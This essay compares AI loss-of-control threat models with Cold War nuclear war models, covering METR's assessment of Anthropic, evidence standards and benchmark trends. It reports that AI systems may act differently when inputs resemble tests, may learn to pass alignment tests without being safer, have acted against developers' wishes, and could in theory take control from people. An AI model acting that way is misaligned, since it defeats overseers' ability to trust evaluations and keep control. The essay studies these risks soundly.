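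The October reviewers saw Anthropic's internal report but not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In November METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore see METR's judgement but can't tell whether they would have reached the same one.

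Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the arrangement is worse than that. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

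These are serious weaknesses, although METR's criticisms show that it does more than approve what Anthropic sends it. The 1975 OTA review also relied on the calculations of the organisation it was checking, but it had the Senate's backing, and METR has nothing comparable.

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety claims. Companies' claims are too general to confirm or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra would therefore have outside investigators collect new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could check both the investigators and the companies. Readers would get more than a one-word rating, although companies would still withhold some information to protect trade secrets.

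### Which demands did the nuclear models meet?

The nuclear models met several of these demands, though often late:

| Demand | Nuclear war models | Murray and colleagues' cybercrime models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | Yes, but often secret for decades | Yes, and public |
| Tests of single steps | Blast, fallout and some others | AI skill on benchmarks, but not its effect on crime |
| Results under different assumptions | Some early on, many more after senators asked | Two levels of AI skill, and two kinds of expert in one model |
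| Recalculation by outsiders | By the 1980s | Partly possible, from a published example |
| A total that matched real events | Never | Not yet |
| A complete list of mechanisms | Never | No |

It is fair to expect AI threat modellers to state their assumptions, test the steps that can be tested, show results under different assumptions, and give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation. Each of these practices exposed errors in the nuclear models. Fallout surveys showed where the models had misplaced debris, and the Pentagon's new calculations showed how much its first estimates had depended on favourable assumptions.

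It is unfair to require a validated estimate of total harm or a complete list of mechanisms before anyone acts. Governments built arsenals, negotiated treaties and planned shelters without either. Validating an estimate for nuclear war would have required fighting one. Requiring the same validation of AI threat models would mean waiting for the catastrophe they are supposed to help prevent.

Threat models for loss of control can meet part of this standard. Anthropic's eight claims are stated assumptions, at least in outline. Researchers can test some of the steps safely, for example by checking whether monitoring catches a model that breaks its rules. They can't test whether an AI system could take lasting control away from people, so the final steps will rest on argument for longer than the early ones. People who warn of this danger should make clear which steps can be tested safely and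 which can't.

### Where the comparison with nuclear models fails

A blast measurement from 1955 was still valid in 1985, but AI systems change within months. In May 2024 a leading model, GPT-4o, solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench exercises. By October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55 percent. An estimate based on either model would soon have been out of date. Some tests also stop being useful because models solve nearly every problem in them, as has already happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can do AI research. An AI threat model should therefore state which systems it covers, and its makers should repeat the tests when new systems appear.

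Unlike a bomb, an AI system may behave differently when its input resembles a test. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that this may be more common than it believes. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but Cotra warns that training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer elsewhere. If so, even many good results could be misleading.

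AI researchers also have no settled theory comparable to blast physics. The cube-root law let analysts use measurements from small explosions to predict the blast from much larger ones. Researchers have no similar way to predict how a model with ten times the computing power will behave, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Extrapolating from a harmless model to a dangerous one is therefore much riskier than extrapolating from 15 kt to 1 Mt.

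In some ways, though, AI is easier to study than nuclear war. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, whereas the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1962. Nuclear analysts could learn from accidents and false alarms, but they had no small nuclear wars to study, while AI developers can learn from failures far short of a catastrophe. Cotra describes a recent wave of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

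### Claims of danger and claims of safety

The same standard should apply whether someone thinks AI is dangerous or safe. A person who predicts catastrophe should name the steps that would lead to it and say which have evidence behind them. A company that rates the risk as "low" should do the same, because "low" is also an estimate of probability. Estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe that are too unreliable to justify restricting AI are also too unreliable to show that a new model is safe.

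The trial by Hong and colleagues is easy to misuse. People could cite the 5.2 and 6.6 percent as reassurance without mentioning that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, or cite the 1.4-fold gain as cause for alarm without mentioning that the range includes no gain. Applying the result fairly to the models of December 2026 would require a new trial.

However, Anthropic can examine its own models, training and monitoring, while most of its critics can't, so it is reasonable to expect more detail from a company than from an outsider who doubts its claims. A company may have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, but then it can't expect outsiders to trust its conclusion as much as if they had seen that evidence.

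The two sides' mistakes may not be equally harmful, even if both sides are held to the same standard of evidence. Restricting a safe model would delay its benefits, while releasing a dangerous one could do irreversible harm. A government might reasonably act on weaker evidence in one case than in the other, as long as it says so.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would support or challenge the risks that any AI policy proposal is meant to address, and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course. The first nuclear winter calculations came only after the superpowers had built their arsenals.
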